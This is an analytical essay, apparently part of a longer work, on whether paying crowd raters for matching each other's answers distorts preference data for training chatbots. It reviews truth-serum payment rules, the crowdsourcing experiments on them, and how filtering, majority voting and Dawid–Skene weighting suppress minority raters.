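If the 140 A-raters all predict that 20% will choose B, and the 60 B-raters predict 40%, the scores are as follows.

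| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Answer score | Prediction score of those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 73.4% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| B | 30% | 24.6% | 0.20 | −0.02 |

B was the less popular answer but more popular than predicted, so a rater who believes the answer is B and reports it earns 0.18 in total. The same rater would earn −0.07 by reporting A and making the same prediction.

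The A-raters were also honest and did worse, but they could not have known this in advance. Each rater's own preference raises their estimate of how many people share it, and they expect the rest of the crowd to have underestimated that number. Raters in both groups therefore expect their own answer to be surprisingly common. Only one group can be right on a given item, but answering honestly gives every rater the highest expected payment.

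The method does not require a true answer, and Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009), in *Collective Revelation*, point out that it can handle a question as subjective as whether someone prefers red or white wine. However, the proof assumes that each person's taste is an independent random draw and that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how common each taste is. That may be roughly true of wine, but religious and secular raters probably start with rather different beliefs about how many people would welcome a religious message. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies related rules to training and evaluating language models, calls the assumption of shared starting beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use. It also proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in those beliefs.

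The Bayesian Truth Serum also needs many raters per item, and preference datasets often have only a few. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example in which people report whether they had a good or a bad experience. Someone who had a good one thinks a peer did too with probability 0.76. With only three participants, this person expects a score of −0.450 for telling the truth and 0.298 for lying. For a very large crowd, Witkowski and Parkes calculate 0.191 for the truth and −0.243 for the lie, assuming the share of good reports is fixed at 76%. The number of participants needed depends on their beliefs, which the requester doesn't know.

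Their own version works with as few as three people, though only for two-answer questions. The requester takes a second rater's prediction, moves it up or down according to the first rater's answer, and scores the result as a forecast of a third rater's answer. For example, if the second rater predicted 34% good experiences, a report of "good" from the first rater moves this up to 68% and a report of "bad" moves it down to zero. If the third rater reports a good experience, the first rater scores 0.90 for having reported "good" and zero for having reported "bad". If the first rater had a good experience, they expect 0.79 from this part of the score for telling the truth and 0.66 for lying.

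This version still assumes that raters start with the same beliefs, and it has a bad equilibrium of its own. If all raters report "good" and predict that everyone else will too, they all get the highest possible score. Waggoner and Chen show that equilibria in which nobody reveals anything are virtually unavoidable in any rule without verification, though a designer can still try to make those equilibria pay poorly.

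### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to do this for two-answer tasks. Their rule needs several tasks per rater but no predictions and only a few raters per task. Suppose raters i and j choose the first of the two possible answers on shares f_i and f_j of their other tasks. Rater i's reward for a task they have in common is

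reward = (1 if they match, otherwise 0) − [f_i × f_j + (1 − f_i) × (1 − f_j)]

The term in brackets is the rate at which the two raters would agree if each gave their usual mix of answers at random. The requester measures each rater's mix on a different set of other tasks, so that the two measurements are independent. Fleiss' kappa also subtracts chance agreement.

One of Dasgupta and Ghosh's motivating tasks is checking images for objectionable content. If 80% of the images are clean and careful raters judge 80% of images correctly, they call 68% of images clean and match each other 68% of the time. A lazy rater who calls everything clean also matches a careful one 68% of the time, so a flat payment gives the lazy rater the same bonus for no work. If everyone is lazy, they match every time and earn even more. Under the new rule, careful raters earn 0.68 − 0.565, or about 0.115 per image.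 A lazy rater among careful ones earns 0.68 − 0.68 = 0, and raters who are all lazy each earn 1 − 1 = 0.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, under their payment rule, everyone making a full effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. They assume that each task has a true answer and that careful raters find it more than half the time. They contrast this with settings where there is no true answer and an honest person may be in the minority.

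The rule can therefore penalize honest answers on matters of taste. For example, a batch might contain pairs with one secular and one religious answer, in shuffled order. Raters choose each position half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. If 30% of raters always prefer the religious answer, each of them matches a random peer 30% of the time and earns −0.2 per pair. They would earn 0.2 by always choosing the secular answer. Switching therefore gains them 0.4 per pair, the same as under a flat payment of 1 per match.

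The requester can remove this pull by recording the choices as "secular" and "religious" instead of "first" and "second". A rater who always chooses the religious answer then matches others 30% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so they earn nothing and would gain nothing by switching to the secular answer. But the 70% who always choose the secular answer also earn nothing, so the payment no longer gives anyone a reason to read.

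### When everyone follows the same cheap cue

Dasgupta and Ghosh model a rater who makes no effort as someone tossing a coin, whose answers are unrelated to anyone else's. But people comparing two chatbot responses can agree with little effort by choosing the longer one, since they can see the difference in length at a glance.

If all raters choose the longer answer without reading and the order is shuffled, they always match, while chance agreement is 50%, so they earn 0.5 per pair. Careful raters whose opinions divide 70/30 on every pair, independently from one pair to the next, match 58% of the time and earn 0.08, about a sixth as much. This does not contradict the proof, because its model leaves out cues that everybody can see.

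One lazy rater among careful ones may also do well. If careful raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time, someone who always chooses it matches them 60% of the time and earns 0.10, slightly more than they do. These numbers are invented, and reading would pay better if careful raters chose the longer answer less than 58% of the time. But the requester can't assume that raters who share a lazy shortcut will match others only as often as chance predicts.

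The requester can deal with length by recording each choice as "longer" or "shorter" before applying the rule. A rater who always picks the longer answer then gives the same response every time and earns nothing. Careful raters still earn 0.06, since they match 58% of the time and chance agreement is now 52%. The requester could also use pairs of equal length. However, both remedies work only for cues that somebody has thought of, and raters could instead choose the answer with more bullet points, the more confident one, or the one that doesn't refuse. Raters could also rely on such cues under a flat payment.

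### Recent rules for preference data

Researchers have begun to design such rules with preference data in mind. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct defence of plain agreement and lists RLHF among its uses. Each rater ranks several answers. For every pair of answers, the rater gains a point if a peer puts them in the same order and loses one if the peer reverses them. If one rater ranks three answers 1, 2, 3 and the peer ranks them 2, 1, 3, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the rater scores 1.

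Chen and colleagues prove that when raters receive a flat payment for agreement, honesty is the best response to honest peers under three main conditions. Before reading, raters must have no reason to expect any particular answer to rank above another. The answers must have a true order. And each rater must be more likely to perceive two answers in their true order than in reverse, though some raters can be much less accurate than others. A rater who thinks answer 2 is better than answer 1 then has evidence that it is, so they should expect a peer to agree and are not tempted to conform.

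The guarantee also covers raters who care about more than their average score, because an honest rater has at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as one who misreports. Raters who need a minimum score to be rehired, an example from Chen and colleagues, should therefore be honest too.

The conditions are plausible for summaries of a news story, where careful readers mostly value the same things and differ in how well they spot omissions. The pair of answers to the grieving user violates at least two of them. Many raters will expect the secular answer to be more popular as soon as they see the topic, and there is no true ranking of the two answers for raters' impressions to lean towards. The theorem allows raters to differ in how clearly they see quality, but it assumes they all want the same things.

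To prevent raters from agreeing on a fixed ranking in advance, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers that each rater sees. This defeats a pact to rank the first answer highest, but it may not defeat a habit of ranking by length, because a rephrased answer can easily remain the longest. Raters who all ranked by length would agree perfectly, and so would match more often than careful raters with imperfect judgment.

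This rule needs at least two raters for each pair. An earlier rule, the bonus-penalty payment, can work with one rater per pair. It scores a rater's choice against two other raters' choices on related pairs. Chen and colleagues say it assumes raters judge pairs in a statistically similar way, so it too has trouble with differences of taste.

*Users as Annotators* describes a way to check raters' work without comparing raters with each other. The requester has two models, one known to be better than the other, answer the same prompt, and treats a preference for the better model's answer as evidence of careful work. This is closer to a gold question than to a matching payment. It works if the weaker answer is worse in ways that nearly everyone minds. But if earlier majority votes decided which model counts as better, a rater with minority tastes could again look careless.

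All these rules assume that raters want money or points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which presents the Bayesian Truth Serum and payments for matching as ways to get honest feedback, notes that raters may also have ideological motives. A B-rater who wants chatbots to respect faith may give up two cents to say so. The same person might exaggerate, choosing religious answers they consider poor to influence the model. The survey cites work on training methods that such raters can't manipulate, which found that these methods produce somewhat worse models.

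### Matching the payment to the question

For a prescriptive task with clear rules, a flat payment for matching one random peer is a reasonable choice. The requester should vary the items enough that always giving the same answer isn't profitable, or subtract chance agreement. The payment suits items that an ordinary careful rater can judge. If only experts can spot an error, the requester should compare experts with other experts. The expert in the example above kept quiet about errors only because the peer was a layperson.

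When the requester wants raters' own preferences, it is safest to pay a fixed amount for the answer itself. Waggoner and Chen mention in passing the option of asking people to be honest and paying them all the same amount. A B-rater then loses nothing by reporting B, whereas a bonus for matching would give them an incentive to report A. Waggoner and Chen set fixed payment aside because it gives no incentive to be honest, and clicking the first answer every time may be easier than thinking. This is a real drawback, but the requester can reward effort separately, with factual questions about the text.

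The truth serums fall between the two. They can make honest answers pay better for people in the minority, but only if those people are unsure how large the minority is and the requester can either estimate the usual share of each answer or collect enough predictions of how others will answer. A requester who wants these predictions can ask for them without making pay for the stated preference depend on the result.

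## What experiments on paying for agreement found

Researchers have tested payments for agreement on crowd workers since at least 2011, and answers usually improved. But nearly all the tasks had a right answer, and on such tasks, higher accuracy doesn't show whether workers read more carefully or just reported what they expected others to say.

Suppose that 150 of 200 raters read the question and the other 50 flip a coin. Of the readers, 105 favour A and 45 favour B, and the coin-flippers split evenly, so A gets 130 votes, or 65%. A matching bonus might lead all the coin-flippers to read, which would raise A to 140 votes, or 70%. Or it might leave the coin-flippers unchanged but lead 15 of the readers who favour B to report A, which would raise A to 145 votes, or 72.5%. If A is the right answer to a factual question, both changes count as gains in accuracy, and conformity produces the larger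 gain. If the question is which reply to the grieving user people prefer, more reading gives the true 70/30 split, while conformity overstates the preference for A.

### Tasks with a right answer

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen social and financial incentive schemes. The 2,159 workers answered questions about a website's content, and the researchers scored five of each worker's answers. The control group averaged 2.08 correct. Workers who faced a penalty for disagreeing with others averaged 2.54, and those who read a description of the Bayesian Truth Serum averaged 2.55. Workers offered a reward for accuracy averaged only 2.21.

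Accuracy rose from 42% to 51% with the penalty for disagreeing. If the workers were divided evenly, each group had about 150 people, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so many schemes compared. The small gain from paying for accuracy could easily be due to chance.

Shaw and colleagues found that the effective schemes combined money with a prompt to think about how other workers would respond. The prompt is probably useful in content analysis, because someone who imagines how others would describe a page is less likely to settle for an odd first impression. But a rater who prefers B for the grieving user will think of A when prompted to consider other people's responses. Workers in India also did worse than those in the United States under every scheme. If the reason was language or unfamiliar subject matter, a penalty for disagreeing would have cost them more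 money even when they tried just as hard.

Faltings and colleagues describe two other experiments from this period. Huang and Fu (2013) had workers count the nouns in a list of 30 English words, and paid a bonus if the count matched that of one randomly chosen worker. This bonus raised accuracy more than one that depended on a gold answer. Harris (2011) asked workers to rate on a five-point scale how well job applications fitted a job description, and rewarded them for agreeing with a human resources expert or punished them for disagreeing. These incentives also improved accuracy, and the rewards improved it most.

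Screening applications takes more judgment than counting nouns. Harris's experiment probably measured accuracy as agreement with the expert. If so, the result shows only that workers moved closer to the expert's view. Some probably read the applications more carefully, while others may have worked out what answer a recruiter would want.

The most detailed evidence that paying workers to match others can work better than paying them for accuracy comes from a map task. In *What Will Others Choose?*, Rao, Huang and Fu recruited 103 Mechanical Turk workers in April 2013. They showed them a floor map of a building and five photographs from inside it, and asked them to put a pin where the photographer had stood. They randomly assigned workers to two groups. They told one group that pay depended on how close their pins were to the true location, and the other that it depended on how close their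 pins were to the majority's. Excluding workers who put pins outside the building or gave almost the same answer every time left 41 people in the accuracy group and 43 in the majority group.

The majority group was more accurate, and its pins lay closer together within each cluster on four of the five pictures. Rao and colleagues compared the groups picture by picture and found a very consistent difference in accuracy (p < 0.001), but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the same people judged all five pictures. If the majority group happened to contain better map-readers, it would have led on every picture even if the payment had no effect.

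Rao and colleagues suggest that the majority rule may have put off people who planned to cheat. This has little support from their exclusions, since they dropped similar shares of workers from both groups, 9 of 50 from the accuracy group and 10 of 53 from the majority group. They also suggest that workers thought harder about which spot others would choose, which helped because that was the right spot in most of the pictures.

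It isn't clear why paying workers for matching answers should work better than paying them for correct ones. Workers may have doubted that the requester would check for correctness, since a requester who already has the answers has little reason to pay for them. They also know that it is easy to compare workers' answers with one another. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

### When the expected answer is wrong

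The hardest photograph in the map task contained none of the landmarks on the floor map. It showed an exit sign pointing towards the exit, but many workers thought the sign marked the exit itself. The largest cluster of pins was in the wrong place in both groups, and a larger share of the majority group placed their pins there. Pins for this photograph were also 28% closer to their cluster's centre, on average, in the majority group, so a requester who looked only at how tightly the answers clustered would have seen an improvement.

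Rao and colleagues think workers chose the sign because they expected others to notice and use it. The pins don't show whether some workers understood the sign and marked the wrong place anyway. Any who did behaved like the expert in the previous section who calls a faulty chatbot answer correct because a layperson will probably miss the error.

Faltings and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers a photograph of a crowd and asked them to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones, of which there were 34. To create a misleading expectation, they told some groups that images like this one contained 60 devices on average. They told other groups that the average was 34, and gave the rest no figure. They also varied the payment. The table shows how far each group's average count was from 34.

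| Payment | No figure given | Told the average was 60 | Told the average was 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents, no bonus | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 cent, no bonus | 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for a "reasonable count" | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for matching another worker | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Peer Truth Serum | not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

These are errors in the group's average, which can be nearly right even if few workers are, because overcounts and undercounts cancel out.

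A flat bonus for coming within one of another worker's count did not clearly help or hurt accuracy. Among workers who had heard the misleading figure of 60, the error was 3.3 with the bonus, compared with 5.6 for those paid five cents and no bonus, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.13). Workers paid one cent and no bonus did about as well as those with the flat bonus, with an error of 2.8. In theory, the bonus could have increased the error caused by the misleading figure, because it rewards the answer that workers expect from others, but these results show no sign of that.

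Faltings and colleagues simplified the Peer Truth Serum to one cent for a match close to the stated average and six cents for a match anywhere else. The error fell to 0.8, which was significantly better than with five cents and no bonus (p = 0.009), though the improvement on the flat bonus fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The terms may also have acted as a hint, because a worker who reads that matches away from 60 pay six times as much could reasonably start to doubt that figure.

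Workers who had been told the correct average, 34, did not measurably move away from it under the Peer Truth Serum, as they should have if they were only chasing the larger bonus. Their error was 2.2, compared with 2.9 for those paid five cents and no bonus, and the difference was not significant. This is decent evidence that a bonus for unusual answers need not produce many false ones, at least among people who do the task once and can't coordinate.

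Some results in the table look like noise. Workers who had heard the right answer and could earn a bonus for a "reasonable count" were off by 9.1, which theories of incentives do not predict. Faltings and colleagues did not randomly assign workers to payment schemes. They posted one version of the task at a time, in batches of 50 on weekday mornings and evenings, so that workers would not notice the differences or choose between them. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways.

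The poor results for the Bayesian Truth Serum may be due to confusion. With this payment, 28.5% of workers found the task difficult and 78% thought the instructions were clear, compared with 9% and 95% with the other payments. Yet Faltings and colleagues used the same description of the method as Shaw and colleagues, whose workers gave some of their best answers after reading it. The description may have helped more in Shaw and colleagues' task, where workers had to interpret a website, than in Faltings and colleagues' task, where they had to count. In both experiments, workers were responding to the description and had little chance to discover how the formula determined their pay.

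### People who reported what they expected others to say

Accuracy scores don't show what a rater privately believed, but researchers can ask raters afterwards. For *On the Relation Between Assessor's Agreement and Accuracy in Gamified Relevance Assessment*, Megorskaya, Kukushkin and Serdyukov, who worked at the Russian search company Yandex, did this with 98 people in six groups. The participants rated how relevant printed web pages were to search queries on a six-grade scale. Each then met a partner who had judged the same pages, and if they disagreed, they tried to settle on one label.

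The control group could win one prize for matching their partners' initial labels most often and another for matching labels from topic experts. A second group heard only about the prize for matching partners. The researchers also planted two people in that group to hint that everyone should give the same label to every page.

Before any discussion, people in the agreement-only group gave the same label as their partners 53% of the time, against 48% in the control group. Accuracy was almost the same in both groups, and neither difference was significant. Discussion raised the share of correct labels from 43.5% to 53.6% in the control group. In the agreement-only group, the share rose from 45.3% to 49%, which could be chance. Pairs in that group also asked a referee to decide on only 6% of pages, compared with 21% in the control group. They had little reason to argue for the right label once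 the chance to match had passed.

Afterwards, some members of the agreement-only group admitted that they had given the label they expected their partner to choose instead of the one they believed was right, which is conformity as defined earlier. Others ignored the two planted instigators and blamed them for cheating. Megorskaya and colleagues don't say how many people did each, and nobody can separate the effect of the prize from that of the instigators.

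Agreement was also less correlated with accuracy in that group (0.23) than in the control group (0.42), though with 16 people in each group, a gap that size could easily arise by chance. A third group, which had no discussions, had a correlation of 0.64, although its accuracy was lower than the control group's. That fits the idea that agreement is a better guide to accuracy when people reach it separately, but this group was just as small.

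In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues observed false reports directly by giving each player a private fact to report. In their online game, 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers played the role of children collecting sweets at Halloween. In each round, each group visited one house, which was equally likely to be one of two types. The sweets were 20% M&M's at one type of house and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and reported its kind to a clown, who paid them according to what they and the others had claimed.

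Under one payment rule, a player earned $1.50 in a round if their claim matched that of a randomly chosen player, and $0.10 if it didn't. If a player had M&M's, the probability that another player also had them was 0.59, and for gummy bears it was 0.66. A player's own sweet was therefore the best guess about another's, so anyone who expected the others to be honest would earn most, on average, by being honest too.

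Honest groups could expect $0.98 a round, but groups that all made the same claim got $1.50. About a third of the players started out honest. By the end of 20 rounds, everyone was claiming gummy bears in 36% of games, and everyone was honest in fewer than 4%. Players said in an exit survey that they had deliberately settled on gummy bears because others were more likely to have received them. Under another rule, which paid most when everyone claimed M&M's, the share of games in which they all did rose from 8% to about 46%.

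The money at stake was small. Players received a bonus equal to their average payoff over all the rounds, so a player who honestly claimed M&M's once while everyone else claimed gummy bears lost about seven cents.

Gao and colleagues also tried a rule that paid little for unanimous claims, as some theorists recommend. In groups of four, players earned $0.15 a round if they all made the same claim, and could expect $0.50 if they were all honest. Under this rule, fewer than 2% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, and none with everyone claiming gummy bears. But only 16% of players were honest throughout, and no game settled into honesty.

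A separate set of players received $0.90 a round whatever they claimed, and two thirds of them were honest in every round. This supports paying a fixed amount when a requester wants to know something only the rater can know. These players also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it's hard to explain the difference between two thirds and about one sixth by that alone.

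Nobody else could check a player's report about their sweets, just as nobody else can check a reported preference. But lying was easier than it would be about preferences, because nobody had a stake in whether a claim about sweets was sincere and the instructions made it clear that false claims were acceptable. Players also met the same people for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' claims after each one. Faltings and colleagues object that the game is far from normal crowd work, and they are right about raters who work alone on a stream of changing items. The game is a better model of the Venezuelan workers who shared guides for matching the majority.

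### Opinions and social norms

Few experiments have used questions without a right answer. In one careful experiment, reported in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen committed to an analysis plan before collecting data. They asked 706 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, how much they agreed with seven statements about, for example, whether torture can be morally permissible and whether people are responsible for their actions.

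The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and paid everyone £1.15 for taking part. The first group received nothing more. In the second, participants could earn another £1 if the quality of their answers ranked in the top third. Those in the third predicted how others would answer each question as they gave their own answer. The fourth group made the same predictions and also read that an algorithm published in *Science* would score how truthful their answers were, with £1 for the top third. The first two groups made their predictions at the end, which kept the amount of work equal.

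The truth serum made no significant difference to any of the seven questions compared with plain payment. Schoenegger's 2021 study had found differences on four of them. One question came very close to significance this time, with p = 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007. But the main test treated one group's answers as the exact expected pattern, although they came from a sample, which makes differences look more significant than they are. When Schoenegger and Verheyen compared the samples in the ordinary way, they found no significant difference between any of the four groups.

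This is evidence that people don't need a complicated payment to give an honest opinion in an anonymous survey, but we can learn little from it about matching payments. Nobody in the plain-payment group would have lost money for holding an unusual view on torture, so there may have been no dishonesty for the truth serum to correct. The researchers acknowledge that a study of this size could also have missed small effects.

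People may have more to hide in other settings. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey in which John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists about their use of questionable research practices. More of them admitted to such practices when the survey used the Bayesian Truth Serum. Few researchers would admit to misconduct they hadn't committed, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Together, the two surveys suggest that a truth serum may help only where something else already discourages honesty.

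Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 payment schemes designed to encourage truth-telling and judged the evidence of their effects to be "limited and generally weak". Results for the Bayesian Truth Serum, for example, are mixed. It was associated with better answers about a website, less accurate counts of cameras and no clear change in opinions about torture. Many of the schemes are also too complex to explain to participants, which makes them hard to test.

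Schoenegger and Verheyen's results also matter to requesters who want raters to predict other people's answers. In the main test, people who made these predictions alongside their own answers differed from the plain-payment group on one of the seven questions. This is weak evidence that predicting affects a rater's own answers, and the difference disappeared in the ordinary comparison. Requesters can still guard against the risk at no extra cost by collecting all of a rater's own answers before asking for any predictions.

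Economists also pay people for matching others' answers when they measure social norms. In a method Krupka and Weber published in 2013, people rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches those of others. *Elicitation of normative and fairness judgments* (Veselý, 2015) applied the method to offers in a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. People gave virtually the same ratings with and without pay for matching. König-Kersting varied how prominent the money and the matching were in two online experiments with more than 1,200 participants, and called the response patterns "remarkably robust".

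So a payment for matching doesn't always change answers. But these participants were rating what is socially appropriate, which already invites them to think about what other people approve of. Someone who personally approves of an action but knows that others don't can honestly rate it inappropriate, with or without a bonus, so the ratings contained little private opinion for the payment to change. The payment could have a much larger effect when people are asked which reply to the grieving user they themselves prefer.

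### The untested case

No known randomised experiment on toxicity ratings, political opinions or choices between AI answers has paid some raters for matching others and the rest a fixed amount, even in work from 2025 and 2026. AI companies may have run such tests privately. The closest published experiments varied something else.

The golden-question study by Liu and colleagues used real preference data but had no group without a bonus. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels suggested by an AI system, and a bonus for the top performers made no meaningful difference to the results. However, the task was objective, and the bonus rewarded performance rather than agreement. The annotators' attitudes toward AI seemed to matter more. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of its mistakes.

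The older experiments give a requester some reason to expect that paying for agreement will improve labels on a prescriptive task with clear rules. Like content analysis, noun counting and map reading, judging whether a chatbot broke a written rule has an answer that a careful person can find. But paying for agreement may fail on items where most people make the same mistake, as with the exit sign.

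Other evidence suggests that paying for agreement could harm preference data. Gao's players misreported private facts for a few cents, and some of Yandex's participants admitted to putting their partner's likely answer ahead of their own. These results show that people can respond as the theory predicts, but they don't show how many of the 60 B-raters would. Raters who care about religion may resist more than players assigned an imaginary sweet. But raters who fear a rejection may resist less, because they have more than seven cents to lose.

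A requester who introduces a matching bonus and sees agreement rise still can't tell why it rose. If 65% of raters chose A before the bonus and 72.5% choose it afterwards, careless raters may have started to read the questions, careful raters may have started to conform, or both. To distinguish these explanations, a test would need to include some questions on which the requester already knows what each rater thinks.

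## Filtering raters and merging their votes

A requester can also raise agreement after the work is finished, by deleting the answers that don't fit. Most requesters delete some answers and then merge the rest into one label per item. Deleting can eliminate careless work, and merging can correct honest mistakes, but either step can remove careful minority judgments from the dataset.

### Measuring agreement

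To filter on agreement, a requester first has to measure it. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters. It uses the same formula as Fleiss' kappa, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, but it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own mix of answers:

chance agreement = (rater 1's share of A × rater 2's share of A) + (rater 1's share of B × rater 2's share of B)

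Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, warn against treating kappa as a measure of quality. In one of their examples, two raters agree on 90% of items, and each uses the more common label 95% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative (−0.05). Kappa is so low because the raters never both give the rarer label to the same item. Conversely, two raters who get every item wrong on a two-option task have a kappa of 1.

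With more than two raters, requesters often compare each person's answers with the majority's. In a small panel, this inflates everyone's agreement rate, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. On the 70/30 question about the grieving user, an honest B-rater on a panel of three matches the majority 51% of the time, but matches a randomly chosen colleague only 30% of the time.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing each rater only with the others, and uses the comparison to decide whether an AI model can replace human raters. A model passes if, for at least half of the raters tested, it matches the others about as well as that rater does, or better. At least one model passed on nine of the paper's ten datasets. But a model that always chose A for the grieving user would tie with every A-rater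 and beat every B-rater, so it should pass easily without ever choosing the response the 60 preferred. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for subjective tasks that takes minority opinions into account.

### What a cutoff removes

Suppose the 200 raters judge a long series of pairs. On 60% of the pairs, all careful people prefer the same answer. On the other 40%, such as those that touch on religion, the 140 A-raters and the 60 B-raters prefer opposite answers. Everyone also slips 5% of the time and clicks the answer they don't prefer.

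An A-rater matches the majority 95% of the time. A B-rater does so on 95% of the ordinary pairs but on only 5% of the contested ones, where it takes a slip to produce a match:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

A requester who removes everyone below 65% will therefore remove the B-raters, along with any coin-flippers, who score 50%. B-raters are just as careful as A-raters, but their scores are much closer to the coin-flippers'.

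If there were no coin-flippers, removing the B-raters raises the agreement between two randomly chosen raters from 77% to just over 90%. But the remaining raters still make mistakes 5% of the time, and the majority chooses the same labels as before. The requester also loses the B-raters' work on ordinary pairs, which was as good as anyone's.

The filter would substantially change a reward model trained on the individual votes. Before filtering, 68% of the votes on contested pairs go to the majority's answer, and the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 0.75. After filtering, 95% of the votes do, and the gap is 2.94, so the model would score contested pairs as if people nearly all agreed on them.

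### Majority votes and weighted votes

After filtering the answers, most requesters merge them by majority vote. With small panels, many items show no sign of disagreement. If 20% of people hold the minority view and three raters judge each item, the chance that all three side with the majority is 0.8³, or 51%. On another 38% of items, one rater dissents and is outvoted. The minority view wins on the remaining 10%, half its share of the population. With five raters per item, it wins on about 6%. Larger panels record more dissent, but a majority vote discards more of it.

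A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, which is a poor rule if some are much more accurate than others. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model for combining patient histories taken by several doctors, and researchers now use it widely for crowdsourced labels. It needs no answer key. Researchers typically start with the majority vote as a first guess at the truth and estimate each rater's reliability from how often they agree with that guess. They then recalculate the likely answers, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeat both steps until the results settle.

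In the simplest version for two options, where both answers are equally common and each rater has one reliability score p, a vote has the weight

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and one with a score of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41, so the second rater's vote counts about a fifth as much. A score of 0.5 gives a weight of zero, which is right for a rater who guesses at random.

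The full model estimates separately how each rater responds to each true answer. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The third rater is more accurate, and category 2 is four times as common, so the model gives category 1 a probability of 11%. If the categories were equally common, that probability would be 34%, and the model would still favor category 2.

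The model can therefore favor a minority judgment when the dissenter has a good record. An expert who spots a factual error that two colleagues missed may prevail if the three have judged enough other items together. Biased raters still provide information, because the model can correct for a habit such as calling too many comments toxic.

There is decent evidence that such models work when there is a right answer. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues tested six models on four datasets, some with many random answers, and found that models that accounted for differences between raters generally did better than the others. Passonneau and Carpenter used the Dawid–Skene model to label the meanings of words in sentences, collecting up to 25 crowd labels per item for less than half the cost of using trained raters. For most items, the model assigned a high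 probability to one meaning, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly.

On matters of taste, the model scores raters with a different preference as unreliable. In the earlier example, A-raters would score about 0.95 and B-raters about 0.59, so a single A-rater could outvote eight B-raters. If the batch contained only contested pairs, B-raters would score 0.05 and their weight would be negative, so the model would count each of their votes for a religious answer as evidence that the secular one was better.

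### Who gets outvoted

Majority voting is a bigger problem when it repeatedly overrules the same raters than when it occasionally overrules anyone. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, checked for this by calculating kappa between each rater's labels and the majority's. In a dataset of 82 raters who labelled emotions in Reddit posts, 27 had a kappa below 0.3 for disgust, though the majority represented raters much more evenly for joy. In another dataset, about 450 of 1,481 raters had similarly low agreement with the majority on whether a text was positive or negative.

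Some of those raters may have been careless, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge, so they also compared social groups in the positive-or-negative task. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The test seems to use about 2,390 data points, although the dataset had only 1,481 raters, so the result may be less certain than it looks. The comparison suggests that majority votes can favour some groups, but group membership is a weak predictor of how often a particular rater will be outvoted.

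Raters with relevant experience are rare on general crowdsourcing platforms, so other raters can outvote them. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled aggression differently from graduate students.

Majority votes can also make labels inconsistent even if every rater is consistent. Suppose two separate panels of three raters judge similar pairs of answers to two grieving users, each pair with one secular and one religious answer. If the rater population is split 70/30 on both pairs, the panels will reach opposite verdicts 34% of the time. A model trained on the verdicts has to treat the disagreement as noise, whereas the individual votes would show that some raters always choose the secular answer and others the religious one.

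### Cancelling work that would probably dissent

Some filtering can happen before a rater answers. To save money on repeated labels, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, predict which planned assignments will produce an answer that differs from the majority's, and cancel them. They do this because, if two raters already agree and a third is likely to disagree, the third label usually won't change the majority's answer.

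Liao and colleagues tested this on pictures of street scenes, with questions such as whether an object was a human being or was on a bicycle. A professional platform had collected more than a million answers from 94 raters, who took 0.9 seconds per answer on average. The researchers replayed these answers and updated their predictions every hour. They could cancel 35% of the repeat assignments and still get the same majority verdict on more than 99.9% of questions. Cancelling the same share at random preserved fewer of the verdicts.

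This makes sense for street scenes, where a rater who says that a pedestrian is not human has probably made a mistake. In the larger of two datasets, the risk of disagreement also varied with how long someone had been working. As a safeguard for disputed questions, the method cancels an assignment only if at least three earlier raters have answered the question and fewer than 20% of them dissented.

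The safeguard would be weaker for preference data. If 20% of people hold the minority view, the first three raters will all side with the majority on 51% of items. On those items, the platform could cancel the assignment of a rater known to dissent, and the item would still look unanimous. The minority's judgments would be missing although nobody had rejected or outvoted them, and the log of answers would not show the omission.

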